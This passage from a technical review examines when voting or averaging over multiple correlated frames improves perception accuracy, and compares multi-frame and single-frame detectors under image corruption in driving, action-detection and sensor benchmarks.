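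This holds for questions with two possible answers. With three or more, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most common one. If a detector calls a bus a bus in 40% of frames, a lorry in 35% and a van in 25%, a vote over enough frames settles on "bus". If the shares for "bus" and "lorry" are swapped, it settles on "lorry". *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes this for language models that answer the same question many times. On questions where a model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

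### One cause behind many frames

A detector can make the same mistake in two frames even though neither frame influences the other. Mud on the lens or a low sun affects every frame in the window, so a detector that misses an object in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the same problem among jurors, who make correlated mistakes if they all heard the same misleading witness, even if they never speak to each other.

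Suppose a camera's lens is clean on 90% of drives and muddy on 10%. The detector is right in 95% of frames when the lens is clean and in 40% when it is muddy, and its errors within any one drive are independent. Over all drives, it is right in 89.5% of frames, which looks well above chance.

| Frames in the vote | Clean lens | Muddy lens | All drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 40.0% | 89.5% |
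| 5 | 99.9% | 31.7% | 93.1% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 24.7% | 92.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

Adding frames to the vote raises overall accuracy at first and then lowers it. After five frames, accuracy on drives with a clean lens can barely improve, while accuracy on drives with a muddy lens keeps falling. As the number of frames grows, the vote tends towards being right on every drive with a clean lens and wrong on all the others.

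This example shows what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tension between independence and competence. Errors become independent only once you group the cases by every cause they share, which here is the state of the lens. But accuracy will probably be below one half in some of those groups. An average accuracy of 89.5% over all conditions is therefore no evidence that a vote will help under a particular fault.

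A frozen camera is an extreme case because every frame in the window is the same image. Dietrich and List (2004) analyzed a jury in this position in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches, but never exceeds, the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors reduces errors in reading the evidence but does not correct errors in the evidence itself. Similarly, running a detector many times on one frozen image, with some randomness in each run, could at best establish what the image shows.

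Dietrich and List also describe a thought experiment that works well as a test of independence. In it, you know that a defendant is guilty, and ten jurors have just voted "not guilty". If their errors were independent, those ten votes would not change what you expect from the eleventh juror. In practice, you would suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect another wrong vote. The equivalent test for perception is to check whether, on a stretch of road known to contain a vehicle, a run of misses makes another miss more likely.

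### How many independent frames a window is worth

Many estimates are quantities, such as the distance to the van, and the simplest way to combine them is to take the mean (which a single wild frame can drag arbitrarily far, unlike a median). Write u₁ to uₙ for the errors in n frames. Let each have mean zero and variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum consists of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

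Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The correlated frames are therefore worth as much as

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones, and this is their effective number. Ten frames with r = 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding frames hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 in this case. A thousand frames would not be worth two.

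The formula comes from survey research, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick credit it to the statisticians Kish and Cochran, and work out how much each further sample adds. At r = 0.1, the ceiling is ten independent samples. The tenth sample adds about a quarter of an independent one, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth. Bay and Yearick also show that the formula holds for unequal correlations if r is the average over all pairs.

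The effective number of frames describes the precision of a mean and can mislead if applied to a vote. In the muddy-lens example, the correlation in correctness between frames from the same drive is about 0.29, so the effective number never exceeds about 3.5, however many frames are combined. A majority vote over three independent frames, each 89.5% accurate, would be right 96.9% of the time. The actual vote levels off at 90.0% because the errors are concentrated on drives where the detector is usually wrong.

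#### Constant offsets

So far the errors had a mean of zero. Now let every reading contain a constant offset b as well, so that the error in frame i is b + uᵢ, with the uᵢ independent. The mean of n frames then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Averaging more frames reduces the random error but not the bias. If a laser scanner overestimates distance by 2 metres on average and its random error is typically 1 metre, the expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5 for one frame and 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 for ten. Taking square roots, the typical error falls from 2.24 to 2.02 metres, and more frames cannot bring it below 2. Averaging also makes the reading look steadier, which may hide the bias from anyone who judges a sensor by its jitter.

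The same scanner error can be described as an offset in one car or as a correlation between errors across a fleet. Suppose the offsets in a fleet average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Of the total error variance of 5, 4 is then common to all frames from the same car, so the errors in any two of those frames have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. Averaging ten frames cuts the expected squared error from 5 to 4.1, a factor of 1.2, as the effective number predicts. For an engineer with only one of those cars, the offset is a fixed error that the car's own frames cannot reveal.

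#### Correlation that fades

Correlation often weakens with time, as when a reflection moves off the windscreen. If neighbouring frames have an error correlation of φ, and frames h steps apart have φ^h, the same sum of variances and covariances gives

n_eff = n / [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − h/n) · φ^h],

with h running from 1 to n − 1. For long windows this is close to n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which deals with false alerts in monitoring systems, gives both forms. For 50 frames with φ = 0.9, the long-window version yields 2.6 and the full sum 3.2. The window is still too short for the approximation to be exact, but by either count most of the fifty frames are redundant.

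Correlation that fades over time does not limit how many independent frames the evidence can be worth, as equal correlation does. Five hundred frames would be worth about 26 independent ones, but at ten frames a second they take 50 seconds to arrive, and by then the van has gone. A faster camera does not solve this. At twenty frames a second, the same five seconds hold 100 frames, but the errors in neighbouring frames are more strongly correlated (φ = √0.9 ≈ 0.95), and the long-window formula again gives 2.6 independent frames. The length of the window in seconds, relative to the time the correlation takes to fade, matters much more than the number of frames in it.

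### Counting the same evidence twice

Some systems add up evidence instead of averaging, and for them a false assumption of independence does a different kind of damage. Suppose a system starts undecided about whether there is a vehicle ahead. Each of five frames is then three times as likely to occur if there is a vehicle as if there is none. If the frames are independent given the truth, Bayes' rule allows the system to multiply these ratios:

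3 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 243.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and each of five camera frames gives 3 to 1 evidence for one of them. If the frames' errors are independent, multiplying the evidence gives odds of 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. But if the camera froze after the first frame, the other four are copies and add no evidence, so the odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%. A system that multiplies anyway still reports 99.6%, but it will be wrong about once in four such cases, rather than the once in 244 its reported odds imply. Its answer is no worse than a single-frame model's, but its confidence is too high, and a planner that uses that confidence to decide whether to brake would take risks it should not.

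One remedy is to count a frame only if it differs enough from earlier ones. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) describes a tracker that follows an object through successive laser scans and combines their evidence to classify it as a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist. If two scans of the object are nearly identical, the tracker treats them as one observation, because using both would make it overconfident. The user sets the threshold for what counts as nearly identical.

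A gentler version gives partial credit. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, worked with a robot that looks for doors and signs. They expected a robot standing still in front of an unchanging scene to learn nothing new after a handful of images. In their simpler model, a second observation has a probability α of being independent of the first, where α grows in proportion to the distance the robot has moved and reaches 1 at 3 metres. The belief that the object is a door then changes by the factor

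α · P(reading | door) / P(reading) + (1 − α).

With the 3-to-1 readings from above, the first image raises the belief from 50% to 75%. A second identical reading leaves it at 75% if the robot has not moved, raises it to 82.5% if the robot has moved 1.5 metres, and raises it to the full 90% if the robot has moved 3 metres or more. The robot can also plan its route through places with more informative views. Velez and colleagues tested this planning in simulated and real trials, and it detected objects better than the methods they compared it with.

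Combining evidence as the robot moves works for errors that come from the scene, such as glare on a glass door, because a different viewpoint changes them. A sensor fault, however, moves with the robot. If the camera is out of focus, an image taken 3 metres away is blurred in the same way, so giving it full weight because of the distance travelled would be a mistake.

### Whether real errors are independent

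The cause of an error gives a first indication of whether it will recur. In *The missing link*, a safety argument for perception in automated driving, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider errors in a car's measured position. They assume that errors due to rain or snow are independent from frame to frame, but expect errors due to a car's reflective surface to recur in every frame. The assumption about rain is reasonable for drops in the air but much less so for drops that cling to the lens.

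#### Noise drawn afresh for every frame

In some experiments, the researchers make the errors independent by design. In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) trained a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses each video frame, combines it with a memory of earlier frames and reconstructs a clean picture. They added random noise to first-person videos, drawn independently for each pixel and frame. After training, they gave the network 100 five-frame sequences and measured the mean squared error of the last reconstruction. They then repeated the test with only the last frame and an empty memory.

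At a noise level of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the error was 0.0052 with memory and 0.0060 without. The gap grew steadily with the noise, to about 0.0018 at a level of 0.5. The theory predicts this, because averaging removes more error when the random part is larger. But part of the gap may exist because the network without memory was the multi-frame network with its memory emptied. A network trained only on single frames might have had an error below 0.0060.

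Even under these favourable conditions, memory reduced the error by only 13%. Averaging five independent readings of an unchanging quantity would reduce the noise variance by 80%, but the network can already remove most of the noise by using neighbouring pixels within one frame, and pixel values change as people and cameras move. Higashi and colleagues also cut off pixel values below 0 and above 1, which introduced a small offset because noise could brighten a black pixel but never darken it. At a noise level of 0.3, the average value of a black pixel would settle at about 0.12 however many frames were used, although a trained network can learn to correct for this.

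The networks' memory caused errors when the scene changed. Higashi and colleagues showed the trained networks striped patterns at a new random angle in every frame, and the reconstructed angle was biased towards that of the previous pattern. At a noise level of 0.3, this bias peaked at 1.8 degrees on average, and it fell to 0.2 degrees for the pattern three frames back. A network trained without noise showed no significant bias. More noise in training made the networks rely more on earlier frames, which lowered their error on ordinary video but raised it when those frames were irrelevant. Higashi and colleagues point out that real visual noise, such as motion blur and objects blocking the view, has a structure that their noise lacked.

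#### Fifty frames on a pavement

Voting helped less in a test on a New York street. Feng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications*, built a system to warn blind pedestrians of construction sites. A volunteer wore the cameras on a half-mile walk past eight sites, which produced 14,886 frames. The system classified 86.3% of individual frames correctly. A majority vote over 10 consecutive frames raised accuracy to 89%, and a vote over 50 frames raised it to 91%. Extending the vote to 60 or 100 frames brought no further improvement.

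If the errors had been independent, a vote over nine frames would have reached 99.6%. Even a vote over three frames would have reached 94.9%, which is more than the vote achieved over any window of real frames, including the window of fifty.

The errors that Feng and colleagues describe differ in how long they last. Graffiti over a construction wall hid the features the detector relied on for as long as the wall was in view. A site across a narrow street or a stack of unused barricades set off false alarms in frame after frame. Blur was shorter and lasted only while the wearer turned sharply. At 30 frames a second, a vote over 50 frames covers 1.7 seconds, so it can correct errors from a brief blur but not from a wall that takes ten seconds to walk past. The vote removed about a third of all errors, probably the short-lived ones, though Feng and colleagues do not break the gain down by cause.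 All of their data come from a single walk on a sunny afternoon, and they chose the 50-frame window on the same video they used to measure its accuracy.

#### Neighbouring frames that change the answer

An image classifier can recognise an animal in one video frame and fail on the next, even when people can hardly tell the frames apart, which seems at first to be further evidence for voting. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected 3,139 groups of similar frames. Each group had one central frame and typically 20 neighbours, mostly from within about 0.3 seconds, and human reviewers confirmed that the frames looked alike. When a group counted as correct only if the classifier was right on every frame, the median accuracy over 45 classifiers fell by 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other.

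If an answer flips between near-identical frames, errors evidently vary over time, and a vote could remove some of them. But the errors were far from independent. The best classifier on the first dataset was right on 84.8% of the central frames. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right on all 20 neighbours in only about 4% of groups (0.848²⁰). It was actually right on all 20 in 70.2% of groups, so the flips were confined to a minority. It is unclear from these figures how many of the remaining groups a vote would get right, because a group counts as a failure whether one frame is wrong or all twenty are.

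The scoring rule also makes the drop look larger. Shankar and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues, who measured accuracy on nearby frames without picking the worst one and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3%. These classifiers date from 2019, and current models may well differ. The method is still useful because it compares frames that contain nearly the same evidence.

#### Runs of misses on the road

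For driving, *TRIM* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how long errors last. TRIM is a monitor that uses a detector's internal activity to predict whether the detector is failing to find an object. It predicted failures one time step ahead as well as it recognised current ones, and only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead, which would be hard to achieve if failures came and went independently. Extending the monitor's window from two to eight frames changed its ability to separate failures from successes by only about 0.005, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, as one would expect if the extra frames largely repeated the first two. However, TRIM's labels record only whether the detector missed something in a frame, not which object it missed. A crowded junction where the detector misses a different pedestrian each time would look just as persistent as one van that it never finds, although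 a vote across frames would still miss only the van.

Driving simulations can deliberately include such runs. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a model with two states, "detected" and "missed", and sets the share of time spent in each state and the average time before a switch, up to 10 seconds. These durations are test settings, not measurements, but the model shows that the chance of a long run of misses depends on more than the per-frame miss rate. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second misses the vehicle ahead in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the vehicle in all ten frames of a one-second window is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If a run of misses lasts one second on average, each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the chance becomes 0.2 · 0.9⁹, or about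 8%.

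## Do multi-frame models beat single-frame models under the same corruption?

A learned multi-frame model usually merges the internal features of several frames before making a prediction, rather than voting on separate predictions from each frame. It can therefore use traces of a van that are too weak for a detection in any one frame, but a bad frame can also spoil the merged features. In the driving tests that allow a comparison, multi-frame detectors mostly score higher than single-frame ones under the same corruption. However, some of them lose a larger share of their clean-data score, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on which single-frame model they are compared with.

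### Ways to combine frames

The simplest way to combine frames is stacking, where the model receives several frames as one larger input and learns during training how they relate. Driving makes this harder because the camera moves. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres between frames taken half a second apart, so a parked van ahead is 5 metres closer in the newer frame, and the model has to infer that the van stood still.

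Many driving models avoid this by combining bird's-eye-view features after correcting for the car's own motion. Suppose that a point at position p on the current map lay at R · p + c on the previous one, where the rotation R and the shift c come from the car's motion sensors. The aligned old map is then

B′(p) = B(R · p + c),

where B is the map from the previous frame. A parked van now occupies the same cells on both maps. A moving van occupies different ones, and the distance between them indicates its speed. The model places the maps one behind the other and passes them through further network layers. In an ordinary convolutional layer, the weights are fixed after training, so the layer treats an old map in the same way whether the camera behind it was working or black.

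Temporal attention calculates the weights from the features themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, divided the surroundings into a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide. For every cell, BEVFormer compares the current features with the aligned old ones and predicts a few nearby positions to sample, since a moving vehicle may have left the cell. It also gives each sample a weight. The result for a cell at p is, in simplified form,

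Σ A(j) · V(p + Δ(j)),

where V is the current or the old map, Δ(j) is the offset of sample j and A(j) its weight. The model then looks up the matching places in the six current images and repeats the whole procedure in six successive layers. Such a model could in principle give a spoiled map little weight, but the standard training recordings contain few spoiled maps from which it could learn to do so.

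BEVFormer is also recurrent. It saves each finished map and uses it as the old map in the next step, so each map can retain traces of much earlier frames. This takes less computation than stacking many maps. In training, each sequence had only three earlier frames, drawn at random from the previous two seconds, but in use the model keeps carrying its map forward throughout the drive.

SOLOFusion, which Park, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Time Will Tell*, combines a long history with a short one. Its purpose is to improve depth estimates, which are the main weakness of camera-only detection. If the car has moved between two images, the position of an object in the older image reveals its distance, much as the difference between two eyes' views does. For a camera that looks sideways from a car driving straight ahead, the formula of Park and colleagues reduces to

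shift in pixels per metre of depth = f · b / d²,

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance the car has travelled and d the distance to the object. A larger shift makes depth easier to judge. It grows with sharper images (a larger f) and with more time between them (a larger b), but using sharp images from a long history would take too much computation. SOLOFusion therefore stacks aligned maps from 16 earlier frames at a sixteenth of the image resolution, and separately matches the two latest frames at a quarter of it. On clean data, a single-frame baseline scored an NDS of 0.349. The short history raised it to 0.389, the long one to 0.479 and both together to 0.495.

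### What a fair comparison needs

Under RoboBEV's eight corruptions, BEVFormer scores slightly higher on average than the single-frame detector DETR3D but loses a larger share of its clean performance. BEVFormer keeps 60% of its clean NDS of 0.517, which leaves about 0.31, while DETR3D keeps 71% of 0.422, which leaves about 0.30. The absolute score matters more for choosing a detector, because the car has to drive with whatever detections remain. The resilience rate, the share of the clean score a detector keeps, matters if engineers have tuned the rest of the system to the detector's clean performance and need to know how far performance can fall.

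Neither number isolates the effect of using past frames, because the two detectors also differ in architecture. BEVFormer fills in a complete map of the surroundings, while DETR3D gathers image features only at candidate points. A fair test would give both models the same backbone (the network that extracts features from the images), image size and training procedure, except that the single-frame model would be trained without past frames. It would also corrupt the past frames in the same way as the current one.

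PETRv2, a multi-frame successor to PETR, may have scored well under corruption because its past frames were clean. Xie and colleagues found that, without any training on corrupted images, it kept 83% of its NDS under Camera Crash, 81% under Frame Lost and 82% in Snow, while PETR kept 64%, 61% and 58%. No other multi-frame detector in the benchmark showed a gain close to this. Each corrupted copy of the validation set has 36,114 images, about as many as six cameras produce at two annotated moments a second over 150 scenes of 20 seconds. The cameras record more often than that, which suggests that the images between annotated moments were not corrupted. If PETRv2 took its past frame from those images, its scores don't show how it would handle a fault that affects both past and present frames. The result is better left out of the comparison until someone checks this.

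NDS comparisons also need care because NDS rewards accurate speed estimates, and a single image contains very little information about speed. When Park and colleagues added one past frame to a single-frame baseline, NDS rose from 0.347 to 0.423, but mAP, which measures only detection, rose from 0.307 to 0.316. The average speed error fell from 1.15 to 0.46 metres per second, which accounts for 0.054 of the 0.076 gain under the NDS formula. A multi-frame detector therefore starts with points for speed, of which a single-frame detector has few, and it can lose those points under corruption.

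### BEVFormer with and without its history

Xie and colleagues tested BEVFormer with its history and in a single-frame version. The table gives each version's NDS and the share of clean mAP it keeps, calculated from their results.

| | NDS, single-frame | NDS, with history | mAP kept, single-frame | mAP kept, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.413 | 0.517 | 100% | 100% |
| Bright | 0.382 | 0.418 | 89% | 80% |
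| Fog | 0.366 | 0.407 | 84% | 75% |
| Color Quant | 0.321 | 0.351 | 65% | 57% |
| Camera Crash | 0.288 | 0.315 | 36% | 37% |
| Frame Lost | 0.264 | 0.302 | 28% | 31% |
| Motion Blur | 0.252 | 0.270 | 41% | 37% |
| Dark | 0.238 | 0.252 | 38% | 33% |
| Snow | 0.179 | 0.186 | 20% | 18% |

The version with history has the higher NDS under all eight corruptions, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 on clean data to an average of 0.03 on corrupted data. Its NDS resilience is also lower under every corruption, averaging 60% against 69% for the version without history.

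The mAP columns are more informative about the effect of history. With history, BEVFormer keeps a slightly larger share of its mAP under the two corruptions that remove images, and a smaller share under the six that degrade all of them. This is what one would expect if earlier frames help mainly when they contain information the current frame lacks. When an image is lost, the previous one may be intact, but in the dark the previous frame is dark too. The differences for missing images are only one and three percentage points, so they are weak evidence on their own.

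Xie and colleagues suspect that BEVFormer is less resilient with history because errors build up in its memory, but part of the gap under Camera Crash comes from worse speed estimates. The speed error of the version with history doubles from 0.39 to 0.79 metres per second, which lowers its NDS by 0.039. The single-frame version starts with a speed error of 0.89 and loses less than 0.001 of NDS from speed. Leaving speed out of the score would narrow the resilience gap from 9 percentage points to 5, and the remaining 5 may well come from the memory.

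To examine BEVFormer's memory more directly, Xie and colleagues fed the model a run of corrupted frames, once with history and once without, and compared its internal features with those it produces from clean frames with history. With history, the feature error grew from one corrupted frame to the next, as expected if each corrupted map contaminates the next one, but it stayed below the error without history in every frame. The test somewhat favours the version with history because the clean reference features also contain history, so a single-frame version would differ from them even on perfect images. A smaller feature error also does not guarantee better detections.

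#### The single-frame rival may be too weak

The single-frame BEVFormer in this comparison is probably the trained multi-frame model with its history switched off, since Xie and colleagues describe the other version as one that turns on multi-frame inference. A network that has learned to rely on a past map may do badly without one even when every camera works. Li and colleagues trained a dedicated single-frame version, which reached a clean NDS of 0.448 instead of 0.413. If that version also kept 69% of its score under corruption, it would average 0.311, practically the same as the 0.313 of BEVFormer with history. The two single-frame versions may not be equally resilient, but much of the measured advantage could depend on which one is used as the baseline.

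The same problem is worse for BEVerse, a detector that uses a fixed window of past frames. On clean data, its smaller version scored 0.467 with history and 0.160 without it, and its larger version scored 0.495 and 0.268. History raised the average resilience of both from just under 30% to nearly 50%. It also lowered the corruption error from 137% to 111% in the smaller version and from 132% to 108% in the larger. (One table in Xie and colleagues' paper prints the last figure as 118%, but the eight values average 108%.) Xie and colleagues contrast this with BEVFormer and suggest that a fixed window is safer than a running memory because errors cannot build up in it.

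These pairs are poor evidence for that, though it may be true. BEVDet, a single-frame detector with the same backbone and image size as the smaller BEVerse, has a clean NDS of 0.404 and an average resilience of 46%. The smaller BEVerse's resilience is 2 percentage points higher than BEVDet's, not 20. It still has a higher NDS than BEVDet under each of the eight corruptions except Snow.

### SOLOFusion's short and long histories

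The most closely matched single-frame and multi-frame detectors in RoboBEV are BEVDepth and SOLOFusion, although its analysis of history does not single out this pair. Park and colleagues developed SOLOFusion from BEVDepth, and Xie and colleagues tested both with the same type of backbone and the same image size. The table shows the share of clean NDS that BEVDepth and three versions of SOLOFusion keep under corruption.

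| | BEVDepth, single-frame | SOLOFusion, short | SOLOFusion, long | SOLOFusion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean NDS | 0.406 | 0.391 | 0.485 | 0.538 |
| Camera Crash | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Frame Lost | 52.8% | 56.2% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| Color Quant | 67.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Motion Blur | 61.9% | 66.6% | 71.3% | 67.7% |
| Bright | 71.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 71.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
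| Dark | 43.3% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Snow | 21.3% | 27.3% | 30.5% | 25.6% |

The combined version keeps a larger share of its clean score than BEVDepth does under all eight corruptions. Its clean score is also higher, so its absolute lead is large. It scores 0.381 against 0.264 under Camera Crash, and 0.346 against 0.214 under Frame Lost. Using history therefore need not reduce resilience. The comparison is imperfect, though, because training details may differ between the two models.

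Combining both histories helped most when images were missing. Under Camera Crash, the short and long versions were no more resilient than BEVDepth, while the combined version gained almost 6 percentage points. Under Frame Lost, it was 8 points more resilient than the short version and 13 points more resilient than the long one. But in Snow and Dark it was the least resilient of the three, and its absolute score was lower than the long version's (0.138 against 0.148 in Snow, 0.263 against 0.281 in Dark).

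The reason for this reversal is not clear. Difficulty matching frames cannot explain it alone. Matching requires the same details to be visible in both frames, and darkness hides details while falling snow adds some that do not recur, but the short version depends on the same kind of matching and kept more of its score. Training also differed, because only the combined version (and BEVDepth) used CBGS, a sampling method that shows the model rare kinds of object more often. In Xie and colleagues' tests of DETR3D, CBGS lowered resilience by 2 percentage points in Dark and 1 in Snow. If its effect on SOLOFusion was similar, it accounts for only a small part of the 9-point gap between the combined and long versions in Dark.

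Even a multi-frame model with a high clean score can lose its advantage under corruption. Sparse4D, another multi-frame detector, has the highest clean NDS in the benchmark, at 0.544, which is 0.12 above DETR3D. Under Camera Crash, that lead shrinks to 0.001 (0.287 against 0.286), and its average corruption error is 100%, the same as DETR3D's. In Snow and Dark, even the combined SOLOFusion scores below DETR3D. Among models that build road maps, those with memory can do worse under corruption than those without it, as a later section discusses.

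These detectors date from 2022 and 2023, and newer designs may handle corrupted history differently.

### A dead camera and frames lost at random

RoboBEV's two missing-image corruptions remove the same number of images on average, but the past images they leave available to a model are very different. In Camera Crash, the front-left camera might produce no images for the whole sequence, so a window of any length contains none from it. Past frames can then help only with objects that another camera saw before they entered the blind area, or with objects near the edge where two cameras' views overlap.

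In Frame Lost, a camera that drops one image may still deliver others. At the hardest level, each image has a one-in-six chance of arriving. The chance of having at least one image from the front-left camera is therefore 1/6 with a single frame, 31% with two frames (1 − (5/6)²) and 95% with the 17 frames in SOLOFusion's long history, including the current one. At the easiest level, the chance is 89% with two frames.

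In an example from Xie and colleagues, BEVFormer still marked vehicles in the front-left view when that camera's image was lost at random, but marked none there when the camera was dead.

Across the benchmark, the multi-frame detectors gained surprisingly little from past frames. On average, 39% of the images arrive under each corruption, so a detector that recovers nothing from the past might be expected to keep roughly that share of its mAP. BEVFormer kept 37% under Camera Crash and 31% under Frame Lost, while the single-frame BEVDet kept 34% and 27%. The smaller BEVerse did better, keeping 38% under Camera Crash and 46% under Frame Lost, as one would expect of a model that can fill random gaps from earlier frames but cannot replace a dead camera. Yet the larger BEVerse kept only 27% under Frame Lost, so the same design doesn't reliably produce the benefit.

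The long version of SOLOFusion has the most puzzling result. At the hardest level, its 17 frames almost always include a view in each direction, yet it kept only 51% of its NDS under Frame Lost, compared with 65% under Camera Crash. The model evidently failed to use the views it received. One plausible explanation is the pattern of the gaps. A failed camera leaves the other cameras' histories complete, so the detector can process them as usual, whereas randomly lost images leave gaps at changing points in every camera's history, and a model trained on complete recordings has never learned to skip them.

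The speed estimates support this explanation. To measure a van's speed, a model needs images of it from at least two moments. Every camera that survives Camera Crash also delivered the previous image, but at the hardest level of Frame Lost, the same camera's previous image is available for only one in six of the images that arrive. In the smaller BEVerse model, the speed error rose from 0.33 metres per second on clean data to 0.50 under Camera Crash and 0.65 under Frame Lost. In the larger model, it rose from 0.33 to 0.48 under Camera Crash and 0.82 under Frame Lost.

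Training on corrupted images barely raised BEVFormer's score under Frame Lost, so training on complete recordings may not be the whole problem. These tests do not measure whether a design that receives a flag for each missing image would do better.

### When only the middle of an action is corrupted

In the driving tests, most corruptions affect every frame. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models that find actions in long videos and mark when each begins and ends. It corrupts only the central 1%, 5% or 10% of each action's frames, with black frames, blur, overexposure, an object in front of the lens or damage from lost data packets. It does not include a single-frame model for comparison, because one frame cannot show when an action such as a long jump starts. The test measures how well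 multi-frame models perform when at least 90% of an action's frames are clean.

Most of the models coped badly. TriDet, the most resilient of them on the sports videos of the THUMOS14 dataset, fell from an mAP of 61.3 to 51.7 on average. Black frames did the most damage:

| Share of each action replaced with black frames | TriDet, older video features (I3D) | TriDet, newer video features (VideoMAEv2) |
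|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 75.2 |
| 1% | 55.6 | 64.4 |
| 5% | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| 10% | 33.1 | 23.6 |

The newer features make the model much better on clean video but clearly worse once 10% of the frames are black. The score of another model, E2E-TAD, fell from 56.4 to 29.2 when only 1% of each action was black.

So few corrupted frames would hardly affect a majority vote, but these models must also locate the start and end of the action. Zeng and colleagues sorted TriDet's mistakes and found that badly placed boundaries lowered its score by 5.5 percentage points without the corruption and 8.1 with it, while wrong labels lowered it by about half a point in both cases. The models evidently still recognised the action but misplaced its start or end. Black frames near the true start or end of an action even improved the results slightly. Zeng and colleagues think the models mistake a sudden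 black frame for a boundary, which helps if a real boundary is nearby but otherwise splits the action in two. A majority of good frames therefore protects an answer that depends on what most frames show, but offers much less protection when the answer depends on where the frames change, because a brief fault is itself a change.

Training can partly repair this weakness. Zeng and colleagues trained the models on videos with single random frames blacked out, both within actions and in the background between them. They also penalised the models for placing boundaries differently in the clean and damaged copies of a video. With the newer features, TriDet's average score on corrupted video rose from 61.1 to 68.3, and its score on clean video also rose slightly. Scores also improved on corruptions absent from the training, such as packet loss (from 63.5 to 70.4). Training did far less for detectors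 with a dead camera, which have no intact neighbouring frames to draw on.

### Dropped frames compared with noise in every frame

In *MATA*, Singh and Chhipa (2026) compared the two situations in one experiment. MATA is a small add-on that lets CLIP, a widely used image model, recognise actions from eight frames of a clip. The task was to assign a dive to one of five types after seeing a single example of each. Only the clip to be classified was corrupted. For dropped frames, they removed one, three or five of the eight frames and filled each gap with the last available frame. The other corruptions applied to all eight frames. The table gives accuracy averaged over three severities for MATA and for D²ST, an earlier add-on of the same kind.

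| | MATA | D²ST |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.1% | 73.8% |
| Brightness changed | 77.9% | 70.1% |
| Image compression | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| Dropped frames | 74.2% | 66.9% |
| Blur | 70.7% | 62.9% |
| Noise | 63.7% | 55.4% |

MATA's score fell 6 percentage points when an average of three frames in eight were dropped, and 16 points when every frame was noisy. This fits the theory, since some frames were still intact when others were dropped, but none were under noise. But the comparison depends on how strong the noise was, and there is no common scale for noise and dropped frames. Compression and brightness changes also affected every frame, yet they lowered the score less than dropping frames did, so the harm depends on how much evidence each bad frame still contains as well as on the share of bad frames.

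It also matters which frame is lost. MATA averages the features of its eight frames, so each contributes an eighth of the final description, but some frames are more informative than others about a brief movement. In a separate test on gymnastics clips, Singh and Chhipa blacked out one frame at a time and measured the change in the gap between the similarity scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The largest change in each clip averaged 0.091 for MATA and 0.064 for D²ST over 20 trials, a small sample. For MATA, the most sensitive frames were usually the third and fourth. MATA is more accurate than D²ST, and part of the reason may be that it concentrates on the decisive moment, which would also make it more vulnerable to a fault at that moment.

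## Sliding windows over industrial and wearable sensors

Many sensors produce numbers, such as temperatures, vibration levels or accelerations, rather than images. Each stream of numbers is a channel, and a frame holds one number per channel. A single acceleration reading from a wrist is hardly enough to tell walking from running, so models for such data nearly always take a window of frames, and often there is no single-frame version to compare them with. It is then useful to ask how much of the window a fault covers and how many channels it affects.

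### What a fault leaves intact

When a fault corrupts some of the readings in a window, a model may be able to recover the lost information from redundancy across time (healthy readings from the same channel at other moments) or across channels (readings from other channels that respond to the same events).

| | Fault covers part of the window | Fault covers the whole window |
|---|---|---|
| Some channels | Healthy readings from the same channels, and other channels | Other channels only |
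| All channels | Healthy readings from other moments only | Nothing |

Suppose a model estimates a tyre's temperature from 50 readings, taken over five seconds, of speed, brake pressure and a few other channels. Over that window, the car slows steadily from 30 to 20 metres per second, but the speed channel sticks at one value for the last fraction q of the window. The latest speed reading is then 10q metres per second too high, and the average over the window is 5q² metres per second too high.

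| Stuck share | Error in latest speed | Error in average speed | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 45 healthy speed readings, and other channels |
| 50% | 5 m/s | 1.25 m/s | 25 healthy speed readings, at least 2.5 seconds old, and other channels |
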